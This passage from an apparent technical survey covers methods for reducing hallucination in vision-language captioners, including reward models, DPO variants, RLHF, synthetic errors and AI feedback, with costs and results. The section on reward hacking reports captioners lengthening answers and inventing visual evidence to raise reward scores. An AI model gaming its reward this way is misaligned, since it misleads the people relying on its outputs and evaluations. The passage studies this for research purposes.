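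The two-label version gave very high scores to analysis, probably because a remark about the mood of a scene is easy to recognise as harmless. Its accuracy did not reveal this flaw, but a developer who used it to select descriptions would get more remarks about mood and fewer facts. The three-label version, with its Accurate and Analysis labels merged, was about as accurate as the two-label one, so Gunjal and colleagues used it from then on.

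### Picking the best of 64 descriptions

The simplest use of a reward model leaves the captioner unchanged. In best-of-n selection, the captioner writes $n$ descriptions of a photograph and a program keeps the one with the best score. For a description with $S$ sentences, the score was

$$-\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} \ln q_s$$

where $q_s$ is the reward model's probability that sentence $s$ contains no hallucination. Lower is better. Three sentences with probabilities of 0.8 score 0.22, while two of 0.9 and one of 0.3 score 0.47, so a single doubtful sentence is costly.

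Annotators then labelled the results on 50 new photographs. The table shows the share of words that were accurate, leaving out analysis.

| Captioner | One description | Best of 16 | Best of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 71% | 82% | 87% |
| LLaVA | 80.5% | 83.4% | not tested |
| mPLUG-Owl | 47.6% | 70.7% | not tested |

Using the reward model to pick the best of 64 InstructBLIP descriptions reduced inaccurate words from 29% to 13%. When it was used to pick the worst instead, only 53% of the words were accurate, so the reward model could clearly tell good descriptions from bad ones. But this method requires generating 64 descriptions for every request, which the researchers considered too slow for real use.

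The reward model was trained only on InstructBLIP's mistakes, but it also improved the other two captioners. For mPLUG-Owl, the table implies that the share of inaccurate words fell from 52.4% to 29.3%, a relative reduction of 44%. The abstract reports a 57% reduction and does not explain the difference.

### Fine-grained DPO, term by term

Training the captioner itself avoids the need for many descriptions. A common method is direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of answers without a separate reward model. For a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ to the same input $x$, the quantity to minimise is

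$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\ln \sigma\left(\beta \ln \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \ln \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

$\pi_\theta$ is the probability under the model in training, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under a frozen copy from before training. Each logarithm measures how much more likely training has made an answer. The function $\sigma$ gives a number between 0 and 1, as it does for the probes. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the frozen copy. The loss falls when training raises the probability of the preferred answer by a larger factor than that of the rejected one.

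M-HalDetect has labelled spans but no pairs, so Gunjal and colleagues changed the loss to treat each span separately:

$$L_{\text{FDPO}} = -\ln \sigma(\beta k), \qquad k = \begin{cases} r & \text{if the span is accurate} \\ -r & \text{if it is inaccurate} \end{cases} \qquad r = \ln \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Now $y$ is a span, and $x$ is the photograph, the prompt and the words before the span. Before training, $r$ is 0 and the loss is 0.69. With $\beta$ at 0.5, as in the paper, halving the probability of the invented "a bowl of fruit" in the kitchen caption lowers the loss to 0.53, and doubling it raises the loss to 0.88. For an accurate span, the effects are reversed. The further a span's probability has already moved in the right direction, the less another step lowers the loss, so extreme changes gain little.

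This training raised the share of accurate words in InstructBLIP's descriptions from 71% to 83%. That is about as much as best-of-16 selection raised it, but the trained model generates only one description per photograph. The share was 83% when the model always picked the most likely next word and 75% when it sampled randomly.

The 83% came from a version that ignored text labeled Analysis during training. When the researchers counted analysis as inaccurate instead, the result was 70%, no better than before training, and 58% with random sampling. They suspect this happened because InstructBLIP often ended a description with a sentence of analysis. Training against that sentence would have made the model less likely to stop there, so it kept writing after it ran out of accurate things to say.

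### Comparing whole answers

Comparing two answers is quicker than marking every span. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, asked crowd workers which of two answers had fewer hallucinations and, if the answers tied, which was more helpful. The researchers collected 10,000 comparisons for \$3,000, or 30 cents each. Both answers came from the version of LLaVA they were about to train.

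They trained a reward model to give each answer one score $r$, using the loss $-\ln \sigma(r_w - r_l)$, where $r_w$ is the preferred answer's score and $r_l$ is the other's. The loss is small when $r_w$ is well above $r_l$. They then trained the captioner with reinforcement learning. It answered new questions, the reward model scored the answers, and training made high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

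The plain version of this training did not reduce hallucinations. The reward model started from the same model as the captioner and often missed the captioner's errors, and the captioner learned to raise its score by writing longer answers. The researchers therefore gave the reward model facts to check the answers against, such as the five human-written captions for each COCO photograph. They also subtracted points for long answers and for wrong answers to multiple-choice questions.

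The models were tested on MMHal-Bench, a set of 96 questions. GPT-4 rates each answer from 0 to 6 by comparing it with a human-written one.

| Training of the 7-billion-parameter model | MMHal-Bench rating |
|---|---|
| Original LLaVA data | 1.3 |
| Plus older human-written answers and captions | 1.8 |
| Plus plain RLHF | 1.8 |
| Plus RLHF with facts and penalties | 2.1 |

More than half of the total rise came from answers and captions that people had written for earlier datasets. Even plain RLHF with the new comparisons raised the score on a test of general helpfulness from 86 to 93, but answers that people or GPT-4 find more helpful are not necessarily more accurate.

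### Correcting the wrong words

Labelling "a bowl of fruit" as wrong does not show the model what to write instead. *RLHF-V* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) had annotators rewrite the hallucinated parts of an answer and leave the rest alone. In the kitchen caption, they would change "black" to "grey" and "three mugs" to "two mugs". The corrected answer and the original then form a DPO pair, with the corrected one preferred, so the two differ only where there was an error.

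Annotators corrected 1,400 answers from a VLM called Muffin. The answers averaged 64 words and 2.65 corrections, which makes about 3,700 corrections in all. Objects accounted for 41% of them, positions for 20% and numbers for 17%. To make the corrected words count for more, the researchers replaced the log-probability of an answer in DPO with a weighted average:

$$\frac{1}{N}\left[\sum_{\text{unchanged}} \ln p_i + \gamma \sum_{\text{corrected}} \ln p_i\right]$$

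Here $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$, and the weight $\gamma$ was 5. $N$ is the number of unchanged tokens plus five times the number of corrected ones, which keeps long answers from dominating.

People then checked 146 answers from each model. The share with a hallucinated object fell from 33.6% to 21.9%, the 35% cut reported in the paper's abstract. The share with any kind of error fell by 26%, from 74.7% to 55.5%. Half of that drop came from fine-tuning on VQAv2, an existing dataset of questions about images with human answers, which lowered the share to 65.1% without any corrections. But VQAv2 didn't reduce object errors, so the drop in those came from the corrections. Giving extra weight to corrected words made a difference of only two percentage points, or about three of the 146 answers.

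Training on 200 corrected answers lowered the error rate about as much as training on 2,000 comparisons from the LLaVA project. When both answers in a comparison have several mistakes, the label does not show which words led the labeler to prefer one answer. At 30 cents each, the 2,000 comparisons cost \$600, so the corrections were cheaper if each answer cost less than \$3 to correct, which is 12 minutes of work at \$15 an hour.

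### Do larger sets of preferences help?

In *MM-RLHF*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) collected far more human feedback. They chose 30,000 questions about images, videos and safety from a pool of 10 million and generated answers with larger models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen2-VL-72B. Over two months, more than 50 annotators scored the answers for helpfulness, faithfulness and ethics, ranked them and explained the rankings. If all the answers to a question were equally poor, annotators wrote a correct one, and if all were equally good, they added deliberate errors to one. The rankings yielded 120,000 preference pairs.

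Questions that called for long answers took annotators more than eight minutes each. There were 9,575 of these about images, so they alone took nearly 1,300 hours, or about €19,000 at €15 an hour.

The results were good, but not for hallucination. The table shows the largest model trained on the data, LLaVA-OV-7B.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe behaviour | 40.2% | 13.9% |
| Wins against other models in conversation | 15.2% | 37.2% |
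| Captions with a hallucinated object | 44.0% | 41.7% |
| MMHal-Bench answers with a hallucination | 38.5% | 38.5% |

The average MMHal-Bench rating still rose from 3.22 to 4.08, so the answers probably became more informative without becoming more accurate. This fits how the data was collected, since annotators scored faithfulness as only one of three qualities, and the mistakes they saw came from other models.

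The reward model learned from the annotators' explanations, which GPT-4o had expanded, to write a critique of each answer before scoring it. On 170 test pairs, it picked the answer that people preferred 85% of the time, compared with 75% for a version trained on the rankings alone. When given the annotators' own explanations at test time, it picked correctly 93% of the time. Much of its error without them therefore came from failing to identify what was wrong with an answer.

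### Why the source of the answers matters

Researchers call an answer on-policy if the model in training is reasonably likely to write it, and off-policy if it is not. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, argue that DPO learns little from off-policy answers. The reason lies in the model that DPO would produce if it worked perfectly:

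$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Training multiplies the original probability of each answer by a factor that depends on the answer's reward $r$. Suppose a model reads a carton of oat milk as "goat milk" with probability 0.9 and as "oat milk" with probability 0.001, and training multiplies the odds of "oat milk" over "goat milk" by 100. The correct reading is still only about a ninth as likely as the wrong one. If the model had started at 0.6 for "goat milk" and 0.3 for "oat milk", the same factor would make the correct reading 50 times as likely as the wrong one.

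Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation*, compared training LLaVA-1.5-7B on its own clean answers with training it on reference answers from existing datasets. A classifier, trained on a language model's labels rather than human ones, picked a clean answer and a hallucinated answer from five that LLaVA had written. After training on these pairs, 13.7% of captions had a hallucinated object, compared with 24.3% when reference answers replaced the clean ones. On MMHal-Bench, 34% of answers had a hallucination after training with LLaVA's own clean answers, and 48% did with the reference answers. Reference answers can also differ in length and style, which may explain part of the gap.

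Yang and colleagues claim that DPO can never teach a model an answer that originally had almost no probability. They count RLHF-V's human corrections as off-policy, yet those corrections reduced object errors by a third. One explanation is that annotators changed only two or three short stretches and left the rest in the model's own words. Yang and colleagues propose fine-tuning the model on the corrected answers first, to make them likely, and then running DPO. They used corrections from GPT-4V, but the same procedure would work with human ones.

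MM-RLHF had LLaVA-OV-7B write eight answers to each question and used reward models to rank them. Training on these rankings worked less well than training on human rankings of larger models' answers. This seems to favor off-policy answers, meaning those written by other models. But the comparison changes both the source of the answers and the method of ranking them, so it does not show that off-policy answers are better. On hard questions, all eight answers were sometimes wrong, so there was no correct answer to prefer.

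Training on a stronger model's answers can even make hallucination worse. Yu, Yao and colleagues fine-tuned their model on 1,200 detailed descriptions by GPT-4V, which processed images at a much higher resolution. The model then mentioned 1.8 times as many objects, and the share of its answers with an error rose from 55.5% to 75.3%, slightly above Muffin's starting rate. It had learned to mention small details it couldn't see. Sun and colleagues warn that human-written answers can have the same effect, because annotators don't know what the model can make out. For example, an annotator who adds the brand name on a distant mug may teach the model to guess brand names.

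### Fewer errors or less detail?

Gunjal and colleagues noticed that their trained model's descriptions had become slightly more generic and perhaps less precise. Their measure, the share of words that are accurate, can't detect this, because a description such as "An animal is near some furniture" is accurate for the kitchen photograph even though it is almost useless.

Lee (2026), in *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?*, measured the loss of detail in four public versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B that other researchers had trained with preferences to reduce hallucination. None of the four learned from human labels, but their training losses resemble DPO's, so training on human labels could also reduce detail. The table covers 500 COCO photographs. Recall is the share of recorded objects that the captions mention, and F1 counts each kind of object once per caption.

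| Model | Words per caption | Kinds of object named | Recall | Hallucinated share of object mentions | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 90 | 3.2 | 80.5% | 14.4% | 76.9% |
| RLAIF-V | 93 | 2.2 | 68.4% | 3.4% | 78.7% |
| CHAIR-DPO | 78 | 2.1 | 65.1% | 3.9% | 76.5% |
| CSR | 75 | 2.2 | 66.0% | 5.5% | 75.7% |
| HA-DPO | 84 | 2.8 | 76.2% | 12.1% | 77.3% |

All four models hallucinated less than the original model but also named fewer kinds of object, and none had a significantly better F1. The drop in kinds of object would not have been apparent from caption length, since RLAIF-V's captions were longer than the original model's.

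Lee then measured how much of the improvement the original model could match by ending its captions earlier, before the small and doubtful objects that tend to come last. Lee raised the probability of the token that ends a caption until the original model's recall fell to RLAIF-V's level. This cut its hallucinated share from 14.4% to about 7.6%, which is 61% of RLAIF-V's improvement, without any training. Across two sets of photographs, stopping early matched 58 to 86% of the improvement from RLAIF-V, CHAIR-DPO and CSR. HA-DPO's improvement was too small for a reliable estimate.

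When Lee made the same three models write longer captions, they regained only 2 to 9% of the lost recall, and about 95% of the extra object mentions repeated something already in the caption. But a large loss is not inevitable. On AMBER, another set of images with listed objects, RLAIF-V's coverage of those objects dropped by less than two percentage points, and early stopping explained only 20% of its improvement.

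There is less evidence for models trained on human labels. In a comparison by Yu, Xu and colleagues, RLHF-V mentioned 46% of AMBER's objects and hallucinated in 25% of its descriptions, while LLaVA-1.5-13B mentioned 52% and hallucinated in 32%. Sun and colleagues' smaller LLaVA-RLHF model mentioned slightly more objects than LLaVA-1.5-7B but hallucinated in 47% of descriptions instead of 35%. These models differ in more than their training labels, so the comparison is only suggestive. *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?* (2026) found the same pattern in other methods for reducing hallucination. None of those it tested on LLaVA-NeXT-7B both reduced errors and increased the information given.

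How a team builds its preference pairs affects the trade-off. In *When Prompts Override Vision* (2026), one way of building pairs shortened captions by more than 70%, while two others kept captions close to their original length. Pairs can also teach a model to hedge. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared answers of similar length in VLFeedback, a dataset with ratings by GPT-4V. The preferred answers contained 1.48 times as many hedges, such as "appears to be", as the rejected ones. Human annotators could create the same bias if their guidelines accept "there may be a dog" when there is no dog. SHEEP's rule of judging the claim behind the hedge should help prevent this.

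A developer can catch these problems by reporting a measure of detail alongside the error rate. Where no list of objects exists, annotators can count the correct, specific claims in each description. If errors and correct claims both fall by half, the model has mostly learned to write less.

### When the captioner exploits the reward model

A reward model is an imperfect detector, and training a captioner against it tends to reinforce outputs that it wrongly scores highly, a problem researchers call reward hacking. The longer answers in Sun and colleagues' plain RLHF are an example. A captioner trained against Gunjal and colleagues' two-label reward model might have filled its descriptions with analysis.

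*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a less visible example. A model answered a question about a chart correctly and earned a high reward, but invented the visual evidence for its answer. A reward based only on the final answer can't discourage this, and a test that checks only final answers won't reveal it, so annotators have to read the explanation as well.

The typical sign of reward hacking is a reward that keeps improving while human judgements do not. Gunjal and colleagues compared the two and found no such gap with best-of-n selection. The average score, where lower is better, fell from 0.97 for a single description to 0.36 for the best of 16 and 0.26 for the best of 64, and the share of accurate words rose each time. But best-of-n can only choose among descriptions that the original captioner would write, whereas reinforcement learning changes the captioner.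 *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, notes that reward models often become less reliable as the model being trained changes. A good result with best-of-n therefore doesn't guarantee one with reinforcement learning, and a team needs people to label some new outputs during training.

### Labels that age

Labels become outdated as training removes the mistakes they describe, and the trained model may make new mistakes that no annotator has seen. Developers therefore often alternate between training and collecting new feedback. Gunjal and colleagues did only one round, which they list as a limitation. Sun and colleagues gave their reward model extra facts partly because they considered new feedback too costly.

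Old labels stay in use for a long time. *Uncertainty-Aware Exploratory Direct Preference Optimization for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) includes the 2023 RLHF-V corrections in experiments with Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a much newer model than Muffin. *StalePO* (2026) uses machine translation to show what can go wrong. Companies have large archives of human corrections to older systems' translations. Most of these corrected translations are now worse than the current model's, but they are still better in a few respects, such as avoiding an error that the current model makes. Training a model to imitate them would fix that error but make the rest of the translation worse. The same could happen with image descriptions if annotators corrected the colour of a cat but kept the clumsy sentence around it.

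A program can label some of a model's new answers without an annotator. *Modality-Balancing Preference Optimization of Large Multimodal Models by Adversarial Negative Mining* (2025) points out that preference data collected in advance can't adapt as the model changes, so it supplements that data with answers the model generates during training, using questions that a program can mark. This works for multiple-choice questions but not for open-ended descriptions.

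New human comparisons are affordable at first. At Sun and colleagues' price, another 10,000 would cost \$3,000. But a comparison is most informative about hallucination when only one of the two answers contains an error. If half of a captioner's answers contain an error, and errors in the two answers are independent, half of the pairs are of this kind and each costs 60 cents. If training reduces the error rate to 5%, only 9.5% of pairs are of this kind and each costs \$3.16. The real price would be higher still, because a captioner that makes an error on a photograph will often make another when it describes the same photograph again.

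## Replacing some human labels with synthetic errors and AI feedback

Developers can avoid the rising cost of finding real errors by planting errors in correct text. Someone who changes "grey cat" to "black cat" in an accurate caption already knows which word is wrong, so nobody has to search for it. However, planted errors may be unlike the ones captioning models make. Developers can also have a model label real outputs, which researchers call AI feedback when the labels replace human ones in training, but the labelling model may miss the same things as the captioning model.

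### Planting errors in grounded phrases

Whitehead, Phillips and Hendryx (2024), in *Pre-Training Multimodal Hallucination Detectors with Corrupted Grounding Data*, worked with grounded phrases, which are phrases that a person or program has matched to part of an image. A correctly grounded phrase is not a hallucination, so replacing it usually creates an error in a known place. They built their data in four steps:

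1. They took about 122,000 answers about COCO photographs from an existing dataset. GPT-4 had written the answers and matched an average of 3.7 phrases in each to the image.
2. In 95% of the answers, they hid those phrases and had T5, a small language model with no access to the photograph, fill the gaps. They blocked the original words, so T5 had to write something new.
3. They kept 75 to 100% of T5's phrases and restored the original wording in the other gaps.
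4. They labelled the new phrases as hallucinated. Half of the time, they also gave that label to the whole sentence.

In "a grey cat sits under a table", T5 might replace "a table" with "a blanket". T5 chooses replacements from the text alone, so its errors should resemble those a captioner makes from its prior more than those it makes by misreading an image. Some replacements are still true. If T5 turned "a grey cat" into "an animal", the sentence would be vaguer but correct, but the program would still label the phrase as wrong.

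The researchers trained detectors on this data and then fine-tuned them on human labels from M-HalDetect. The detectors had to find the spans themselves, and a span counted as correct only if its IoU with the annotators' span was at least 0.5. The table shows F1 in percent, with and without training on the planted errors.

| Detector's base model | 500 human labels: without / with | 1,000: without / with | 10,000: without / with |
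|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 21.8 / 25.2 | 19.4 / 26.2 | 29.6 / 30.4 |
| LLaVA-1.6 7B | 23.8 / 26.5 | 24.1 / 27.3 | 30.0 / 30.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 22.8 / 26.6 | 21.0 / 25.9 | 30.0 / 30.9 |
| LLaVA-1.6 13B | 18.0 / 25.3 | 18.6 / 23.4 | 31.5 / 31.5 |

With planted errors, 500 labelled descriptions gave better results than 1,000 did without them, on all four models. If F1 rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of labels between 1,000 and 10,000, those 500 descriptions did as well as 2,500 to 4,300 would have without planted errors. At the €0.50 per description assumed earlier for M-HalDetect, that saves €1,000 to €1,900. The estimate is rough because the scores are noisy; two of the detectors trained without planted errors got worse when their human labels doubled.

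With 10,000 human labels, adding synthetic errors raised scores by at most one point. The synthetic errors made a weak detector cheaper to train but hardly improved the best detectors, which still scored only about 31%.

### Imitating a captioner's mistakes

In *HalLoc*, Park, Kim and Kim (2025) tried to make planted errors more realistic. They started from questions about photographs with known answers and gave each question a wrong answer. Some wrong answers moved a property from one object to another, such as a "glass shelf" in a room with a glass window. Others used things that often occur together, and some were mistakes that LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP had actually made. The researchers kept a model's mistake only if three VLMs agreed that the image did not support it. GPT-4 then took a correct text and replaced the part that answered the question with the wrong answer, or added a phrase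 if no part did. It also checked the result, with up to three attempts per question.

This produced 155,953 samples. When planting errors in captions, GPT-4 succeeded with 57% of objects and 61% of scenes (such as the weather or the type of place), but only 33% of attributes and 30% of relationships. Crowd workers earning about \$18 an hour checked 300 samples and found that 91% of the planted errors really were errors, so about 9% of the planted labels were wrong. If each judgement took a minute, having two workers check 300 samples would cost \$180, while having one worker label the whole set would cost about \$47,000.

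*ZINA* (Wada, Matsuda and colleagues, 2025) combined human labels and synthetic errors in a dataset called VisionHall. For the human labels, 211 crowd workers marked errors in 6,854 descriptions by twelve VLMs. For the synthetic errors, the researchers had o3-mini, an OpenAI model, insert errors into descriptions in which the workers had found none. The text around each inserted error therefore has the style of a real VLM description.

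o3-mini also recorded which errors depended on others. For example, if a caption mentions a nonexistent bowl of fruit and then places it beside a lamp, the second error exists only because of the first. A program made different versions of each description by removing an error and everything that depended on it, which gave 20,000 samples.

The detector trained on VisionHall, also called ZINA, had an F1 of 45% on 400 human-labelled descriptions, compared with 29% for GPT-4o. It is hard to attribute this lead to the planted errors. ZINA uses one model to mark errors and a second to review the marks, and a single model trained to do both jobs scored 21.9%, barely above its 21.3% without training. ZINA also receives a long human-written caption of every photograph, which a team checking new photographs wouldn't have. GPT-4o scored 27% with the same captions and no photographs.

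### Do planted errors resemble real ones?

Wada and colleagues compared the real and planted errors in VisionHall:

| Type of error | Share of real errors | Share of planted errors | Words per real error | Words per planted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 41.6% | 37.4% | 1.47 | 1.15 |
| Attribute | 31.1% | 15.8% | 1.32 | 1.01 |
| Number | 10.5% | 15.4% | 1.18 | 1.07 |
| Relation | 9.1% | 13.1% | 1.78 | 1.25 |
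| Named person or place | 4.6% | 10.4% | 2.99 | 1.77 |
| Text in the image | 3.2% | 7.8% | 1.79 | 1.50 |

The researchers consider the two sets similar overall. Attribute errors are half as common among the planted errors because the researchers deliberately favoured rare types, which is useful for training and easy to change. Planted errors are also shorter in every category. But the table doesn't show whether errors in the two sets are equally hard to notice. A captioner is most likely to call a grey cat black in poor light, but a program that edits text may make the same error about a cat in full sunlight, where it is easier to notice.

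Training results give stronger evidence that planted and real errors differ. Whitehead and colleagues also tried mixing their planted errors with the human labels instead of training on the planted errors first. With 10,000 human labels, mixing cut the F1 of the LLaVA-1.6 13B detector from 31.5% to 19.1%. The extra data should have helped if planted and real errors were interchangeable. The researchers suspect that noise and differences between the two datasets caused the drop, and the planted set was also twelve times the size of the human one. Training on planted errors first works better because the human labels come last and can correct what the detector has learned.

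Planted errors may also be easier to find. *MHALO* (Cai, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on real errors that people had marked and on errors planted in maths solutions. Its own detector averaged an F1 of 43% on two sets of real errors and 63% on two planted sets, while GPT-4o averaged 32% and 45%. The maths could explain some of the difference, and both detectors also did well on a small third set of real errors, with 61% and 56%. But in SHEEP, Gemma 3 also did better on people's deliberate mistakes than on models' real ones. HalLoc's detector reached an F1 of 71% on captions with planted errors, but it may not do as well on real captions.

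Some developers train the captioner itself on planted errors, pairing a good answer with a corrupted version. In Lee's comparison, HA-DPO, which trains on such pairs, reduced hallucination much less than RLAIF-V, whose rejected answers came from the captioner. POVID, another method with synthetic rejected answers, lowered the hallucinated share of object mentions by only 0.7 percentage points. The methods differ in other ways, but these results fit the earlier evidence that a captioner learns little from answers it would rarely write.

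### From written principles to separate claims

AI feedback avoids this problem because a model can label the captioner's own errors. The approach became well known through *Constitutional AI* (2022), in which Anthropic trained a text-only assistant to be harmless without any human labels for harm. People wrote a short list of principles, and a language model judged answers against them. People still supplied the labels for helpfulness, so the method only partly replaced human feedback. One of its aims was to let developers change the training objective without collecting new human labels, which is also attractive for hallucination detection because the labels go out of date quickly.

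Hallucination is harder to judge than threatening language in one respect, because a language model can recognize a threat from the text alone but needs the photograph to check whether a cat is grey.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF-V*, made the judgement easier by splitting answers into claims. The captioner first writes several answers to the same prompt, so that they differ in content but not much in style. A language model splits each answer into factual claims and turns each claim into a question, such as "Is the cat black?" An open VLM then gives a probability for "yes" and one for "no". The score of an answer $y$ is

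$$S(y) = -\,\#\{\text{claims } c \text{ in } y : p_{\text{no}}(c) > p_{\text{yes}}(c)\}$$

or minus the number of claims the VLM rejects. If it rejected "black", "three mugs" and "a bowl of fruit" in the kitchen caption, the score would be −3, and another answer with one rejected claim would be preferred. The captioner trains on these pairs with DPO, writes new answers and repeats the process, four times in all.

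Splitting answers into claims before the VLM rated them raised human evaluators' agreement with the resulting preference pairs from 66.7% to 96.7%. Agreement was 92.3% for an existing dataset labelled by GPT-4V. The test was lenient, because evaluators counted as agreeing even if they found the two answers equally good.

The score is also flawed because it subtracts a point for each rejected claim but adds nothing for a correct one, so an answer can score higher by making fewer claims. The researchers balanced the answers' word counts, but an answer can still use the same number of words to describe fewer objects. That may be why RLAIF-V's captions named fewer kinds of object in Lee's test without getting shorter.

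### Results against human-labelled training

Yu, Zhang and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B using labels from LLaVA-NeXT, a larger open model. The share of descriptions with a hallucinated object fell from 54.5% to 10.5%, a relative cut of 81%. People also checked 146 answers for errors of any kind, and the share with an error fell from 67.1% to 44.5%, a relative cut of 34%. RLHF-V, which was trained on human corrections, had errors in 55.5% of the same kind of answers, but it is a larger model with a different base.

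A closer comparison therefore used the same captioner, LLaVA-1.5-7B, and the same prompts. After training on RLHF-V's human corrections, 28.5% of its descriptions had a hallucinated object, compared with 10.1% after training on AI feedback. But the human corrections included no answers from LLaVA-1.5-7B. The result shows that fresh AI labels on a captioner's own answers can reduce hallucinations more than old human labels on other models' answers. Testing whether models label better than people would require paying people to label the same fresh answers.

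Adding RLHF-V's human corrections to AI feedback reduced object errors further than AI feedback alone. Evidence from text-only models indicates that AI feedback can match human feedback but may not add to it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, concludes from earlier work that the two can perform equally well on summaries and dialogue. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), summaries from a model trained on both kinds of feedback won only 48% of comparisons with those from a model trained on human feedback alone.

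Newer methods use models at more stages. For models that write out their reasoning, *Seeing Through the Chain* (2026) uses feedback from stronger models to help select the preferred reasoning and deliberately induces hallucinations to provide the rejected reasoning.

Alqahtani, Alharthi and Behzad (2026), in *Beyond Seeing*, used models to check labels that had come from AI feedback. Two commercial VLMs reviewed 8,386 preference pairs, and a pair passed if either approved it. They rejected 568 pairs, or 1,254 when the instructions included two worked examples. A third model tried to repair the rejected pairs, and a fourth checked the repairs.

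Checking the pairs had little effect on the captioner. The share of descriptions with a hallucinated object was 53% before training and about 38% after training on the unchecked pairs. With checked pairs, it was 36% using the first instructions and 40% using the second. The checked versions used a different training loss, so these small differences may not come from the checking. Nobody audited the pairs by hand, so we can't tell whether 568 or 1,254 was closer to the number of bad ones.

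### The price of an AI label

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* estimated in 2023 that comparing two summaries cost \$0.67 with a human annotator and \$0.06 with a language model, excluding the cost of training annotators and setting up the model. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists 2026 prices of \$1 to more than \$10 for a human preference and less than \$0.01 for an AI one. Human feedback has therefore gone from about 11 times the price of AI feedback to more than 100 times. Some projects pay less than \$1 for human feedback, though. Sun and colleagues paid \$0.30 for each comparison of two answers about an image.

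Labelling with an open model requires computing time instead of a fee. Yu, Zhang and colleagues needed 48 hours on a machine with eight processors to collect feedback on 16,000 prompts. At \$1.75 per processor-hour, the rate quoted earlier for a small training run, that comes to \$672. If they kept two pairs for every prompt, which was their maximum, each pair cost about 2 cents. At Sun and colleagues' price, human labelling of 32,000 pairs would have cost \$9,600.

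### Do the labeller's blind spots reach the captioner?

Supporters of AI feedback can cite these prices and scores that equal or beat those from training on human labels. Critics reply that the scores often come from models similar to the one that did the labelling, and that the trained model also misses whatever the labelling model can't detect.

The first criticism applies to some of RLAIF-V's results but not to the most important one. GPT-4 graded two of the tests, but people checked the 146 answers in which errors fell by a third. That drop is much smaller than the 81% cut in object errors. A developer who measured only object errors, which are the easiest to check automatically, would have greatly overestimated how reliable the answers were.

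The second criticism is partly right. A captioner can become more accurate than its labeller. LLaVA-NeXT made an error in 53.4% of the human-checked answers, while the smaller model it had labelled for made one in 44.5%. Checking single claims helps, and dropping ties also makes the pairs cleaner than the labeller's individual verdicts. Suppose two answers differ in one claim, which is true in the first and false in the second. If the labeller rejects false claims with probability $h$ and true ones with probability $f$, independently, then

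$$P(\text{right preference}) = h(1-f), \qquad P(\text{wrong preference}) = f(1-h)$$

and the rest are ties. With $h = 0.8$ and $f = 0.1$, 72% of pairs are right, 2% are wrong and 26% are ties. Without the ties, 97% of the pairs are right.

By the same arithmetic, training makes the captioner worse when the labeller makes a systematic mistake. If the labeller usually reads "oat milk" as "goat milk", $h$ might be 0.3 and $f$ 0.6 for claims about that carton. Then 42% of pairs favour the wrong reading and only 12% the right one, so training strengthens the error. Labelling more pairs doesn't help, because the extra pairs have the same bias. The textbook describes human labels as having high noise but low bias. AI labels tend to have low noise but high bias, and collecting more of them averages out only the noise.

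RLAIF-V's results hint at such a blind spot. In one experiment, a VLM called OmniLMM labelled its own answers for training. The share of its human-checked answers with an error fell from 52.7% to 35.6%, so it could find many of its own mistakes when asked about one claim at a time. GPT-4 also compared OmniLMM's answers with GPT-4V's for trustworthiness. On 85 questions about visual details, the average win rate rose from 55% to 68%. On 39 questions about text in images, it stayed at 32%, even though the training prompts included a dataset about reading text. Thirty-nine questions are too few to be sure, but a model that misreads text in an image when describing it could easily misread it again when checking.

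### The work left for people

People still have to write the guidelines, and small changes in them matter. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* compared two summarisers trained on labels from the same model, one set made with basic instructions and the other with detailed ones. The summariser trained on the basic-instruction labels won only 41% of the comparisons. In *Beyond Seeing*, adding two worked examples more than doubled the number of rejected pairs. A team choosing between two versions of its instructions needs some human labels to see which gives better results.

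Using synthetic errors still requires some human labels. Whitehead and colleagues' detectors were trained on synthetic data and then on at least 500 labelled descriptions, and Wada and colleagues needed annotators to find error-free descriptions before o3-mini could insert errors into them.

Human labels are hardest to replace in the test set. Yu, Zhang and colleagues used none for training, but they used people to build a new test. They rejected GPT-4V as a judge of images because it often got the existence and number of objects wrong. Annotators, paid an average of \$10 an hour, corrected and extended draft descriptions of 120 images over at least three rounds. The final descriptions averaged 706 words. GPT-4 then graded answers against these descriptions, and people agreed with 96 out of 100 grades, compared with 85 out of 100 on the older MMHal-Bench. If the work took three hours per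 image, the descriptions cost \$3,600, more than five times the estimated cost of labelling the training data.

A team can estimate the hallucination rate more precisely by combining a small human-labelled test set with AI labels. Suppose a model marks 8% of 100,000 sentences as hallucinated. Annotators check a random 1,000 of them and find hallucinations in 10%, while the model marked only 7% of that sample. The model's rate was three points too low on the sample, so the team adds three points to the 8% and estimates that 11% of all the sentences are hallucinated. If the annotators and the model disagreed on 5% of the sample, this estimate is about as precise as one from 1,800 human labels alone. The benefit shrinks as the model misses more hallucinations, and if it finds none, the team has to rely on the 1,000 human labels.

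## Using vision-language models as detectors

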